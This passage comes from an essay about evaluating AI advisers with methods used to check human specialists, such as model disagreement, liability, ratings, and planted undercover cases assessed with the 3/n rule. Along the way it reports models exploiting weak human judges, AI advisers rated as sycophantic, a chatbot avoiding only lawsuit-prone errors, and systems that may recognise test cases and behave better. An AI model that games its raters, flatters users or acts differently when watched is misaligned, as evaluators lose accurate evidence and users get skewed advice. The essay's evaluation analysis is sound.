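Disagreement between models is still worth investigating. On the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. But with that many models and a few possible answers, one will often be right by luck, and a judge who can't read Colombian law doesn't know which one.

With AI, a judge can easily separate advice from work by asking one system what needs doing and a different one to do it, and the extra diagnosis costs almost nothing. An AI system earns no fee, but its developer may earn one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models that had an incentive to recommend sponsored products. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect of that incentive in every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. Few customers could change a commission-paid adviser's recommendations so easily.

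Liability can't apply to the AI system itself, which has no money to lose. It can apply to the company that built or sold it, which can then change the system for every customer at once. In these experiments, "liability" meant that the expert could not leave a problem unsolved, but a real court would need evidence of harm and of who caused it. The hospital chatbot shows that a company may respond by avoiding only the mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

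Human ratings play the same role in training AI as reputation does in choosing a specialist, and have the same weakness. The drivers who returned to the firm that passed their cars were rewarding a pleasing verdict, and models trained by weak judges learn to exploit those judges. Trust isn't a good guide either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, though also more sycophantic. What they gave to charity didn't depend on which adviser they had, or on whether they had one.

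Of the ways to check a human specialist, the undercover customer carries over best to AI systems. Gottschalk and colleagues had to send a man to 180 dentists, but a judge can put 180 planted cases to an AI system in minutes and repeat them with the patient richer, poorer or better informed. If the system recommends no unnecessary treatment in 180 cases, then by the 3/n rule, its rate of recommending it on cases like those is below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. The judge has to repeat the test for each new version, and a capable system may recognise a planted case and behave better than usual.

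Somebody also has to know the right answers. The dentist experiment worked because the researchers knew that the patient's cavity didn't need filling. If nobody knows the right answer to any case, rerunning the system shows only whether its answers are consistent.
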